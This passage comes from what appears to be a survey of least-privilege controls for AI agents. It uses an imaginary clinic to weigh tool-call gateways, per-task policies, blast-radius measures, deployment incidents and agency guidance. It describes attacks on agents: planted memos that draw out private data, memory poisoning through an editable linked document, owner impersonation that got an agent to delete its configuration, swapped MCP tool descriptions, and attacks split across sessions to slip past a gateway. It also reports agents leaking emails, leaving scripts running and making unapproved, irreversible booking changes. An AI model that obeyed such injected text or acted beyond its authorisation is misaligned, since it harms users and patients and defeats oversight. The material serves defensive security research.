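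To estimate how much of this harm remains, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulated 13 tasks with a completely compromised model that tried every attack in a fixed library.

| Control on tool calls | Attack success rate | Runs with a severe action |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 92% | 62% |
| Thorough checks on arguments | 62% | 8% |
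| Permissions bound to the task | 23% | 0% |

The attacks that got past the strictest control put false statements in a report the agent was supposed to write, or a phishing link in an email it was allowed to send. More argument checks wouldn't stop these attacks, because the arguments are valid. The average harm was 0.69 out of 10, but the score depends only on the tool used. Writing a file scores 3 whether the file contains a typo or a false drug allergy, so the clinic would need its own scale.

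Aljumaily and colleagues also tested two real models from the older Qwen2.5 family. The larger one proposed the attacker's call in 84% of attacks, and the task-bound control let 7.7% through. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) treats proposing a call and executing it as separate events, because a policy can stop a harmful call from running without making the model any less compromised.

Narrow database permissions also leave ordinary editing possible. In Kaya and colleagues' trials, these permissions stopped agents from deleting whole tables on most systems but usually still let them delete rows. On four of the database systems, the permissions hardly changed the loss of original rows, and deletions requested by an injected instruction caused between a third and just over half of that loss. Backups help with this kind of harm. When the team used a script to make a fixed set of mistakes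 in four relational databases, the vendors' minimum backup setup undid every loss of protected rows.

A policy written for each task can narrow the permitted actions further. In Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues' *Sapien* (2026), a model reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes rules for the allowed sequence of calls. If the user asks to refund whoever sent money last week, the agent must first list the transactions and can then pay only a sender and amount from that list. The team, mostly at Google, checked whether each policy would allow any attack by a fully hijacked agent. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, they ruled out 62–85%, about twice as many as lists of permitted tools did. Such rules can't fully check meaning, such as whether an email summarises a document faithfully, so an agent can still misuse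 the content of a permitted call. Sapien also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, so the clinic couldn't safely generate a policy from a patient's message.

### Private data in the arguments of a permitted call

An agent can also disclose data by putting it in an argument of a call it is supposed to make. Suppose the clinic's assistant is allowed to send referrals to an outside laboratory, using a tool that has a notes field. An attacker plants a document saying that the laboratory requires each patient's full medication list. The assistant has legitimate access to that list, the tool and destination are approved, and the notes field accepts any text.

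In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models act on such claims. They asked five models to prepare a product offer for an invented customer. The context included the customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. The task did not allow the model to pass on any of these, but the tool had fields that could hold all four.

The team varied two parts of the prompt, an untrusted memo and the privacy rule. The memo condition had six levels of pressure, from no memo to one in which a supposed compliance lead declared the details mandatory. The privacy rule had four levels of strictness. Each model received every combination once, for a total of 120 sessions. The team counted a disclosure if any of the four details appeared word for word in the arguments.

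| Privacy rule in the prompt | Sessions with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 |
| General instruction to minimise data | 18 of 30 |
| Explicit ban on sharing the four details | 14 of 30 |
| Ban tied to purpose and destination, with priority over any memo | 8 of 30 |

The models disclosed at least one of the four details in half of all sessions, and an average of 3.25 in those sessions. In 20 of these sessions, the prompt stated no privacy rule, so the model had never seen the restriction it broke. The fairer figure is therefore 40 of the 90 sessions in which the prompt stated a rule. Under the strictest rule, the two DeepSeek models disclosed nothing, while the three Claude models disclosed data in 8 of 18 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in four of its six sessions under that rule, the same as with no rule.

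Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest overall rate, at 5 of 24 sessions, but ten of its responses contained no arguments the software could read, and the team counted those as harmless. The study covers one task, with one session for each combination, and doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026. The software captured the calls without sending them, so the results show what the models tried to disclose.

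Monitoring what a model writes to the user would have missed many of these disclosures. The DeepSeek models accounted for 26 of the 60, and their text never mentioned an exception to the rule. Dong and colleagues propose checking a tool call's arguments just before it runs. Their monitor checks where each protected value came from and whether the policy allows it in that field, for that purpose and destination. In a replay of 12 sessions, it blocked all 12 prohibited calls. In a second replay with mixed permissions, it blocked nine prohibited calls and allowed three legitimate ones. It recognises only exact values and pre-registered conversions, so a paraphrase could get past it.

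Under all three limits, a disclosure of this kind involves one patient per request and a destination on the approved list. The clinic can reduce it further by removing the notes field or having the server fill it in. Even fixed choices can carry some information. The earlier booking example had 160 possible combinations of request type and slot, and a choice among 160 carries

$$\log_2 160 \approx 7.3 \text{ bits}.$$

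Identifying one of 1,000 diagnosis codes takes about ten bits, so two such calls would be enough if the attacker could see the resulting requests.

### Harmless calls that do harm together

A policy that checks each call separately can miss harm that comes from combining calls. *Mind the GAP* (2026) gives a medical example in which an agent queries a patient list and then a medication database. The agent is allowed to make both queries, but the combined results reveal restricted information. *ChainCaps* (2026) uses the term "permission laundering" for chains of allowed calls that transform or mix restricted data until it reaches a forbidden destination.

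Calls that are each permitted can still disclose too much in total. In *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the model Qwen3-30B shared calendar information for a user who had agreed to limited disclosure. In 22 of 60 runs, it made only permitted calls but went over the user's limit. With a guard that compared each call with the task's purpose, 20 of 60 runs still went over. A guard that tracked the running total stopped every run that would have exceeded the limit and blocked none of 120 legitimate runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit.

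Other combinations are invisible even to a guard that sees an entire run. Suppose an assistant may use the fact that a time is busy, but not the reason. It offers ten o'clock if the user has an ordinary meeting at another time and eleven o'clock if that meeting is a confidential interview. Each offer is fine on its own, but the choice reveals the reason. For any two runs $t$ and $t'$ with the same purpose, the rule should be

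$$D(t) = D(t') \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(t) = \alpha(t'),$$

where $D(t)$ is the information the assistant may use and $\alpha(t)$ is what it discloses.

A single run can't break this rule, because a run always matches itself. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never flags a compliant run therefore can't flag anything. Pandey and colleagues also tried nine language models as monitors. Eight approved every step of a constructed violation in all 30 repetitions. When shown both runs together, eight of the nine flagged the violation every time.

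The proof shows only that such leaks are possible, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced none in 80 runs. The clinic can prevent this leak by removing the reasons from the calendar before the model reads it, as OBPE does with forbidden fields.

Another approach is to ban specific combinations of actions. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a gateway that records what an agent has done in a session and can, for example, refuse external email after the agent has read confidential documents. This reduced the attack success rate from 100% to zero on 544 data-theft cases from the InjecAgent test. The result depended on a complete list of banned combinations, since removing one pair raised the rate to 39.9%. Where a single permitted call did the harm, 60.4% of attacks still succeeded. On AgentDojo, another test, utility fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved risky actions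 and by 13.9 when the gateway refused them.

An attacker can get around Muruaga's gateway by splitting an attack across two sessions, because the gateway's record resets with each session. If an agent starts each request with a fresh context, every request may count as a new session. The clinic's gateway should therefore keep its own record after the agent's context ends, so that it can detect, for example, that the assistant has moved the same patient's appointment five times in a week.

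### When the gateway, broker or policy fails

These estimates assume the software around the agent works. Muruaga excludes attacks on the gateway and its policy, as do Aljumaily and colleagues. Tiffany and colleagues write that "an adversary-controlled policy is equivalent to no policy at all". An attacker who controls the clinic's gateway can request any patient's record, and $k$ returns to 40,000. Controlling the broker may also give them the credentials for every other service it handles.

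A badly written check can have a similar effect without a break-in. Aljumaily and colleagues tested 33 working variants of their attacks against several versions of the gateway. Simple checks on the arguments let through 18, more careful checks let through six, and permissions bound to the task let through one.

The clinic can limit the damage with a separate rule in the database, such as a cap of 300 records a day for the assistant's account. The assistant needs 200 on an ordinary day, so the cap would rarely block legitimate work. An attacker who controlled the gateway for ten days would get at most 3,000 records instead of 40,000. Reaching the cap would also alert staff, who might then stop the attack on the first day. The cap works only if neither the gateway nor the broker can change it.

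### Can blast radius be measured?

The simplest measures count what an agent can reach. *SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, describes earlier methods that count the resources accessible to a user in a graph of permissions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds a natural stopping point, namely everything a compromise can reach before it needs a new authorisation decision. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates expected harm as

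$$\text{probability of a harmful action} \times \text{severity} \times \text{blast radius},$$

with blast radius measured in records, accounts, systems or dollars. It includes permissions that the agent never normally uses, since an attacker may use them. Severity falls if someone is likely to detect and repair the damage in time.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, defines blast radius as a distance between resources in an organisation's hierarchy. If the smallest unit that contains both resources is $D$ levels below the top, the distance is

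$$F \times 2^{-(2D+1)},$$

where $F$ is between 1 and 2 and rises with sensitivity. An agent's score is the largest distance between any two resources it can reach, including through other agents it can influence.

This score doesn't measure how much damage an agent can do. If all the clinic's records are in one unit three levels down and $F$ is 1.75, an agent scores about 0.014 whether it can open two records or all 40,000. An agent that can open one equally sensitive file in each of two distant departments scores 0.875, which is 64 times as much. Parisel acknowledges that the distance ignores time and treats reading a resource the same as deleting it, and the paper reports no experiments. The method is more useful for reviewing how agents are connected. If the booking assistant writes comments that a billing agent reads, reviewers can count the billing agent's permissions as within the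 attacker's reach.

Muruaga's measure is closer to something a gateway can enforce. Each resource gets a score from 0 to 1 based on how many people or systems it affects, how hard the harm is to undo, and how sensitive the data is. An agent can use a resource only if the resource's score fits within the remaining budget, and passing work to another agent can't increase that budget. The budget can stop an agent after a few risky actions, but the score for one record can be close to the score for thousands. In Muruaga's sample scores, a customer's personal record gets 0.72 and an entire production database gets 0.88.

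*FactGate* (Wu, 2026) instead counts the distinct facts that a database releases for an approved task. Retries and subtasks share one limit, and a repeated fact counts only once. This is the most concrete of the three proposals, but FactGate accepted only 55% of 40 test queries written by language models, and its queries cost 22 to 144 times as much as direct ones. It also doesn't limit what an agent can infer from the answers. Each new task gets a new allowance, so a limit of 20 facts per request would still let the clinic's assistant release 40,000 facts over 2,000 requests. To limit the damage from a long attack, the clinic would also need to cap how many different patients' data the assistant can read each day.

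## What has been learned from deployments in sensitive settings?

The clinic is imaginary, and most of the measurements so far come from simulated accounts. Real deployments add mistakes that simulations leave out, such as a key forgotten in a settings file. Reports on real deployments are less exact than benchmarks. They usually describe what went wrong and what people changed, but not how much the change helped.

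### Two weeks with unrestricted agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks with almost no limits and invited 20 AI researchers to break them. The agents used OpenClaw on separate virtual machines, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 as the model. Each had an email account, access to the chat service Discord, files that lasted between sessions, and a shell that could run any command. Each could edit its own operating instructions. Every agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it.

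Some agents disclosed emails to people other than their owner in response to ordinary requests. One researcher told an agent that time was short and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent returned 124 entries, most of them unrelated to that researcher, and later the full text of nine emails. Another agent managed a mailbox where the team had planted a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. It refused a direct request for the Social Security number but disclosed everything when a researcher asked for the whole email. A gateway that took the requester's identity from a login and returned only that person's messages would have blocked both disclosures, however the requests were worded.

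Another attack relied on memory. A researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and save a link to the document in its memory file. The document was on a website where the researcher could keep editing it, and the researcher later added a list of banned members and "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. The agent tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server and, without being told to, shared the link with another agent. If software had cleared the agent's memory after each request, the link would have been deleted, although the agent might have found it again in the chat history.

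Agents also left programs running. A researcher asked an agent to keep checking a file, and it started two scripts with no stopping condition, then reported that the setup was complete. A sandbox that lasted only one request would have ended both scripts.

In one case, however, a fresh context helped the attacker. A researcher changed their Discord display name to that of the agent's owner. The agent detected the wrong account number and refused again in the channel where it had already refused this person's requests. In a new private channel, it had no record of the earlier refusals and accepted the name. It then followed instructions to delete its memory and configuration files and hand over administrative access.

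An agent that starts every request with an empty context has the same disadvantage each time. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's account number in the agent's instructions, but the model would still have to compare it with the sender's. It is safer for software to check the sender's account number before the model reads the message.

Other attacks failed. Agents ignored fake system commands and did not follow instructions hidden in encoded text or a picture. One refused to forge a sender's address, and another refused to alter stored emails even though it could reach the files. Shapira and colleagues did not document every failed attempt or try to estimate failure rates, so their study shows that these agent failures can happen but not how often.

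### Incidents outside the laboratory

On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government agency responsible for cyber security, describes the incident as an agent achieving its user's goal in a way the user had not approved, with no attacker involved.

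The gym's booking system should have let each customer change only their own bookings, and only for permitted dates. The assistant could not then have made these changes through the normal interface. The clinic could have the same problem with assistants that patients run at home. Limits on its own assistant don't apply to those, so the clinic's booking system has to check every change.

Overly broad credentials have caused other problems. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a weakness in how people used GitHub's MCP server. Users gave its tools blanket permission to act for them, which could include reading and writing to all their repositories. Malicious or compromised tools could then copy private material into public repositories without the user noticing. A secret broker alone would not have prevented this, but a credential for a single repository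 would have limited any leak to that repository. The token behind the deletion at PocketOS, described earlier, also had far more permissions than the task needed.

Adding limits after an incident can be expensive. After a 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reports that meeting its new security standards was very costly and delayed its research. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, permissions that remain in force even when nobody needs them. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*; Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI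 says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

### Nine agents at a health-care technology company

*Caging the Agents* describes nine OpenClaw agents at a health-care technology company whose subsidiaries serve large hospital networks. Its author, Maiti, is a vice president at Commure and founded and runs the security firm nFactor Technologies, so the paper is not an independent assessment. In February 2026 the agents had shell access, no firewall and no limits on outgoing traffic, much like those in *Agents of Chaos*.

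An audit on 11 March found four problems that Maiti rates as high severity. One agent's shell startup file, which runs when a command line opens, contained 12 keys, including one for GitHub and one for the service that runs the model. A second agent's startup file also contained a key for that service. On two machines, any program could read the file that held all of the agent's credentials. Six of the nine machines had no findings above low severity.

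Automated procedures fixed all four problems the same day by removing the keys from the startup files and tightening the file permissions. But they also saved backups of the startup files, which may still contain the keys. Maiti doesn't mention cancelling the keys, and unless someone did, anyone who had already copied one could still use it. Four medium-severity findings, about settings files and tokens in the agents' working folders, remained open.

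The company improved its standard machine setup in steps, and the paper lists what each version included.

| Control | 3 February | 16 February | 9 March | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | In shell startup files | In a protected settings file | In a protected settings file | In a proxy, out of the agent's reach |
| Outgoing traffic | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Filtered by domain name | Only to listed addresses |
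| Isolation | None | None | Separate user accounts | Sandbox |

The paper's body describes the design as the "current migration target", although the abstract describes it as already deployed. The abstract also reports results from 90 days, but the dated steps cover only about five weeks, from 3 February to 11 March. The results therefore describe the earlier setups and can't be used to judge how well the proxy, the sandbox or the list of addresses works.

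The audit also found differences between the standard setup and the actual machines. From 16 February, the standard setup kept credentials in a protected file, but more than three weeks later the audit found 12 keys in a startup file on one machine. That machine may still have been running an older version of the setup, or someone may have added the keys by hand. An organisation that checks only its standard setup would not detect either problem.

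Maiti also compared the planned design with the eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos*. Maiti claims in the abstract that the design covers all eleven, but in the body claims direct protection for nine. One of those nine needs no defence because it is about two agents helping each other download research papers, which leaves eight. Maiti made the comparison by matching each case to a control, and does not report attacking the finished design.

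At least one of these matches is doubtful. Maiti expects the list of permitted addresses, along with labels on untrusted text, to prevent the disclosure of emails. But the agent disclosed them in its reply to the person who asked, through a chat service it was allowed to use. A network rule can't block an improper reply while allowing a proper one to the same address. The model may ignore the labels, and Maiti acknowledges that this layer is the most fragile.

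The planned design still lets agents run shell commands inside a sandbox, and it doesn't give each request a fresh context. A successful deployment would therefore be evidence for credential proxies and network limits, but not for all three limits together. Maiti estimates that the sandbox adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection, compared with the 0.5 to 3 seconds the model takes to reply.

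The auditor is itself an agent with access to all nine machines. Maiti considers it the most valuable target in the fleet and keeps a record of its actions that the auditor can't change. As an alternative, Maiti suggests a scanner that isn't an agent. An ordinary program can search files for keys and check their permissions, so it could have found all four serious problems without reading any text as instructions.

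### What large providers offer

Organisations can now buy some of these limits instead of building them. Amazon released the policy system for its AgentCore gateway to all customers on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The system uses the Cedar language described earlier, and administrators can write rules in everyday language for the service to translate into Cedar.

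AWS also offers a log-only mode, which records what the policy would have decided but blocks nothing. A bank could run it on ordinary traffic for a few weeks to see how many legitimate requests the policy would block. Millstone and colleagues could not measure this with their five unaffected tasks. The policy does not protect the bank until someone remembers to switch enforcement on.

A small error in Amazon's own documentation illustrates why people should check each rule. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated requirement is that only an employee called John may process refunds, up to and including $500. The accompanying rule permits amounts where

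$$\text{amount} < 500,$$

so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. John would probably notice this and report it. He might not notice that the rule doesn't limit the number of refunds. An agent hijacked while acting for John could issue refund after refund of $499 unless another control stopped it.

In October 2026, Microsoft published a guide to limiting tools in Foundry, its platform for building agents. It advises developers to write down what an agent may do before they connect any tool, and illustrates this with a hypothetical agent that reviews invoices. The agent may read approved invoices from one storage container, but it may not list, upload, overwrite or delete them. It may read at most 20 per run, each no larger than 5 megabytes, so a hijacked run can expose no more than 20 invoices.

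Microsoft advises against giving an agent a general tool such as `run_sql`, which runs any database command, when its job needs only something like `get_invoice`. Developers also choose whose identity the agent uses. Several agents can share one identity during development, an agent in production can have its own, and an agent that handles a person's data can act with that person's permissions. Microsoft says developers still have to narrow the permissions of whichever identity they choose. Microsoft's Foundry platform stores the login details with the connection to the service, outside the prompt and the agent's code.

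OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a much simpler, optional setting intended for a small group of people at high risk, such as executives and security teams. OpenAI introduced it in February 2026 for organisations, including users of ChatGPT for Healthcare, and extended it to personal accounts in June. Lockdown Mode restricts or switches off live web access, images in responses, research and agent features, live connections to other services, and file downloads. ChatGPT can still read saved copies of web pages, because reading them sends no request outside OpenAI's network.

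ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is meant to block the last step of data theft, in which the agent sends the data out. An attacker's text can still reach the model, for example in a saved web page, according to OpenAI's explanation quoted in Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). That text might make an answer wrong. OpenAI also does not guarantee that data can't get out, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users*.

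Part of the remaining risk comes from connected apps. Administrators choose which apps, and which actions in each app, stay available in Lockdown Mode. If the clinic let an email app send messages to any address, it would reopen the route the mode is supposed to close. Letting the app only read messages would avoid this. OpenAI says that most users do not need Lockdown Mode and would lose many of the product's features by using it.

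### What health-care law requires

In the United States, the clinic would have to follow the HIPAA Security Rule, which protects electronic health information, and a related rule on reporting breaches. Maiti identifies the provisions that matter most for agents. The last column of the table shows which part of the clinic's system would help with each.

| Provision | What it requires | What would help |
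|---|---|---|
| 45 CFR 164.312(a) | Only authorised people or software may have access | Tool rules tied to the patient's login |
| 45 CFR 164.312(b) | The organisation must record and examine activity | Logs in the gateway and broker |
| 45 CFR 164.312(e) | The organisation must protect data as it travels over networks | Encrypted connections to approved services |
| 45 CFR 164.404 | The organisation must give notice of an unauthorised disclosure within 60 days | A log of which patients' files the agent opened |

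The access provision already covers software, so the clinic has to authorise its assistant for the records it opens. The audit provision is harder to meet if several agents share one password. A good log also limits how many people the clinic has to notify.

These provisions do not prescribe the three limits. A clinic could have all three limits in place and still break the law if its policy let the assistant open records it had no reason to see. Maiti found no published regulatory guidance on the security of autonomous agents in health care as of March 2026. The month before, the US standards agency NIST had announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative that prioritised agent identity, authorisation and security, but it had not yet published instructions for implementing them.

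### What security agencies recommend

The NSA warns that using the Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not by itself make a system secure. Finance, law and other industries use the protocol, but it makes authorisation optional, and many implementations never check who is calling. It recommends that tokens expire but does not require it, and it leaves most decisions about logging to developers. A clinic that connects its assistant to an MCP server therefore has to supply these protections itself.

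Approving a tool once may not be enough either. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server alongside a trusted one for WhatsApp. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it with a harmful one after its second use. The new description led the agent's software to expose WhatsApp messages. A list of approved tool names would not have caught the change, but software could catch it by storing a fingerprint of each approved description and refusing the tool if the description changed.

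Six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have published broader advice. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends a list of approved tools and versions, and a central policy check for every request. It warns that a permission checked only at startup can remain in force after circumstances change. It also recommends that credentials expire when a job ends, and that agents stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain.

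The agencies illustrate the danger with an invented procurement agent at a company or government department. To save effort, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. Because the attacker acts through the agent's account, the logs look normal and staff take longer to notice. The agencies say the people who run such a system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

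This advice strongly supports tool limits and short-lived credentials, but supports fresh contexts less. The agencies recognise that memory gives attackers another way in. They mainly recommend ranking instructions by priority and having the agent consider how trustworthy each source is, which relies on the model's judgement. They do not ask organisations to empty the memory between requests. They also recommend listing forbidden actions as well as approved ones, despite the weakness that Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out in lists of forbidden actions.

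The agencies refer readers to the Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026, published by the software security organisation OWASP, for descriptions of particular threats. They caution that existing frameworks, including OWASP's 2025 list for language models, focus on weaknesses in the models and may miss some attacks specific to agents.

The agencies' most restrictive recommendation is that organisations use agents only for low-risk tasks that are not sensitive, and never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Read literally, this would rule out an assistant that opens patient records, even with all three limits in place. Yet the agencies also give detailed advice on approving high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if nobody used agents for such work.

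They suggest classifying each action by its likely impact and whether someone can undo it. Under that test, the clinic could reasonably start with an assistant that can view free slots and move appointments but has no access to diagnoses or the reason for a visit. Letting it open medical records would need a much stronger justification.

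## How can a restricted agent be kept useful?

If a clinic's assistant can only view free slots and move appointments, it will soon get requests it can't handle, such as arranging an interpreter or scheduling a patient's blood test and check-up on the same day. Somebody has to foresee which tools and data such requests need. Where nobody did, the fixed policies described earlier blocked legitimate work. The obvious fix is to add a permission after each refusal.

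Each added permission may be reasonable, but they pile up. Suppose staff add 20 permissions in a year, and 1% of requests need each one. The average request then needs 0.2 of them, while an attacker who hijacks any request can use all 20. According to Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, companies' agents typically already start out with every tool their role might need for any task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) attributes this to agents' flexibility, which makes them valuable and so tempts developers to give them broad access from the start.

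The gateway's checks won't reveal this drift, because a call can comply with the policy even if the agent should have lost the permission months ago. *CreepScope* (2026) therefore distinguishes between authorising each call and keeping permissions minimal over their lifetime. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), a useful agent needs authority that can change, but the more serious a change is, the harder it should be to make.

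### Writing a policy for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a policy for each request and revise it as the agent works. Suppose a user asks an agent to do whatever a certain email says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools to read email, look up the account and post to Slack. This widens the policy, so Progent holds the change for approval. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model limits posts to that name. Progent applies this change immediately because it narrows the policy.

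Ordinary software decides whether a change widens the policy. Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows. Progent applies a new policy $P'$ without approval only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, can check this by looking for a call that $P'$ allows and $P$ doesn't. If there is none, the change can only remove permissions.

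With GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another test of agents under attack, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same on both. In these tests, Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user by automatically approving every widening of the policy. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model writes before the agent has read any outside text. That policy alone cut the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

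Later updates are riskier because the model has to read a tool's result to write them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that an attacker's text in a result may cause an update to loosen the policy. Progent's solver detects any loosening, but somebody still has to judge whether the task requires it.

The solver also can't catch an attack that narrows the policy. Suppose the user has approved posts to anyone on Slack, and an attacker's text causes the model to restrict posts to the attacker's account. Progent applies the new policy because it allows less than the old one. The attacker gains no new permission, but the policy now blocks posts to the intended recipient while still allowing posts to the attacker.

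MiniScope avoids having a model write the policy at all. In Zhu, Tseng and colleagues' *MiniScope* (2025), software calculates the permissions from OAuth, the standard that lets people connect an app to an account without giving it their password. OAuth divides access into scopes, each of which covers a group of the operations a service offers. Often several scopes cover the same operation, so the software has to choose. The agent submits its plan, and MiniScope selects the scopes that minimise

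$$\sum_v \text{cost}(v)\,x_v,$$

where $x_v$ is 1 if it selects scope $v$ and 0 if not. The selected scopes must cover every operation in the plan, and a scope costs more the more operations it allows. MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have.

Language models were worse at making this choice. Proprietary models found the best set of scopes 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%. But counting operations is a crude measure of danger, since a scope with two operations that delete records is rated less dangerous than one with three that only read them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is only one best set. Because scopes cover kinds of operation, a hijacked agent with permission to send email can send it to anyone.

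Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, address this with a system called PAuth, in which each service works out from the user's request exactly which calls to expect. If a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account, Chase expects a transfer to Citi of

$$\text{amount} = \frac{\text{Citi balance}}{4}.$$

Before the agent acts, a model at each service translates the request into a short program. Ordinary software then turns that program into rules and checks every call against them. For example, if the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but asks the user about a payment of $101. The agent can't invent a balance, because Citi signs both the figure and a record of how Citi produced it.

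Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for example by changing the recipient of a payment. PAuth blocked all 634 calls and let 71 of the tasks run without asking the user anything. The other 29 tasks lacked details that the services needed, such as the new amount of a rent payment. After the team added these details, all 100 tasks ran.

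Outside a test, someone else has to add the details. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent do this before it submits the task. If the new rent is in a letter, the agent has to read the letter first, and an attacker may have written it. PAuth's protection then depends on the user checking the completed request carefully.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework, AgentSandbox, that also limits the information an agent receives. A permanent agent keeps the user's profile and creates a temporary agent for each task. A filter gives the temporary agent only the personal details it needs, so an agent booking a flight need not receive the user's social security number. The temporary agent disappears when the task ends, like the clinic's fresh contexts.

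On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentSandbox had an average attack success rate of 4.3% and a utility of 82.0% without an attack. Utility without an attack was 83.8% for an undefended agent and 71.2% when a filter removed whole tools. The paper gives the undefended attack success rate as 58.84%, but its results for the four settings average 44.35%, and 58.84% is the undefended agent's average utility under attack. AgentSandbox learns its data-sharing policy by trial and error and stores it as instructions to a model, so the policy is less certain to hold than rules that software enforces.

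| System | What sets the permissions | What they can restrict | If the task needs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model, with a solver checking its changes | Tools and argument values | An approver decides, or an automatic setting does |
| MiniScope | A calculation over OAuth scopes | Groups of operations | The user approves more scopes |
| PAuth | A model at each service, then fixed rules | The exact call, including calculated amounts | The user sees the unexpected call |
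| AgentSandbox | Learned instructions and fixed rules | Personal data and outside messages | The agent may ask the user to justify sharing more |

All four systems assume that the user is honest, but the clinic can't assume that about every patient. The clinic can still use a generated policy if it also has a fixed one and the gateway allows only calls that both policies permit, as under OBPE. Progent supports this with permanent prohibitions that no generated policy can override, and Noyan proposes a similar limit for each role.

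### Asking a person to approve more access

The Model Context Protocol advises developers to start with minimal scopes and request more when the agent needs them. This works only if the person who receives the requests reads them.

Products differ in how often they ask users for approval. In late 2025, according to Zhu and colleagues, Claude asked before every call to a custom MCP server, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex asked only about actions it classed as high risk. Users who connected a service such as Gmail to ChatGPT or Claude approved a set of permissions once, at the start. Asking about every call can interrupt the user several times in one task, since 44 of the 100 tasks in the PAuth test needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five.

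On AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's policy updates needed approval, partly because the agent could use non-sensitive, read-only tools from the start. In a clinic, even reading a record is sensitive, so more updates would need approval. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use under MiniScope and found a confirmation rate of 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user.

These rates don't show how carefully people would read the requests. Sharma and colleagues argue that users can't realistically check a stream of low-level calls, so they switch on automatic approval. Zhu and colleagues warn of decision fatigue. Both concerns are plausible, but the evidence here comes from argument and simulation, not from tests with real users.

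Staff attention would fade, probably because they would review many requests and rarely see an attack. If 6% of the clinic's 200 daily requests needed approval, staff would decide 12 a day, and at 60% they would decide 120. If one approval request in a thousand came from an attack, staff deciding 12 a day would see an attack about once every 83 days, after approving nearly a thousand legitimate requests.

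In tests by Shi and colleagues, 1.0% of attacks succeeded when software approved every widening, and none did when a person reviewed every policy and removed unsuitable rules. The second result depends on the reviewer being alert to security and, for instance, never allowing payments to just any recipient. Automatically refusing every widening was safer than approving them all, and it takes no staff time. A clinic could therefore refuse most widenings automatically and have staff decide only the few that patients need.

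Approvals also need to expire, or they add to the drift. MiniScope lets the user refuse a scope, or allow it once, for the session or always. Session permissions end with the session, but "always allow" lasts until the user revokes it. The clinic could remove the "always allow" option. If the same exception keeps coming up, staff could write a narrow tool for it, such as one that books an interpreter for an existing appointment.

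### Training agents to choose the weaker tool

Even a careful policy may leave an agent with a choice between a narrow tool and a more powerful one. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how models choose. They wrote 544 scenarios with six tools each, three low-privilege and three higher-privilege, and checked that any of the six could do the job alone. The first call to each low-privilege tool failed with a temporary error. The model had five turns, and they counted it as over-privileged if it used a higher-privilege tool before trying all three low-privilege ones.

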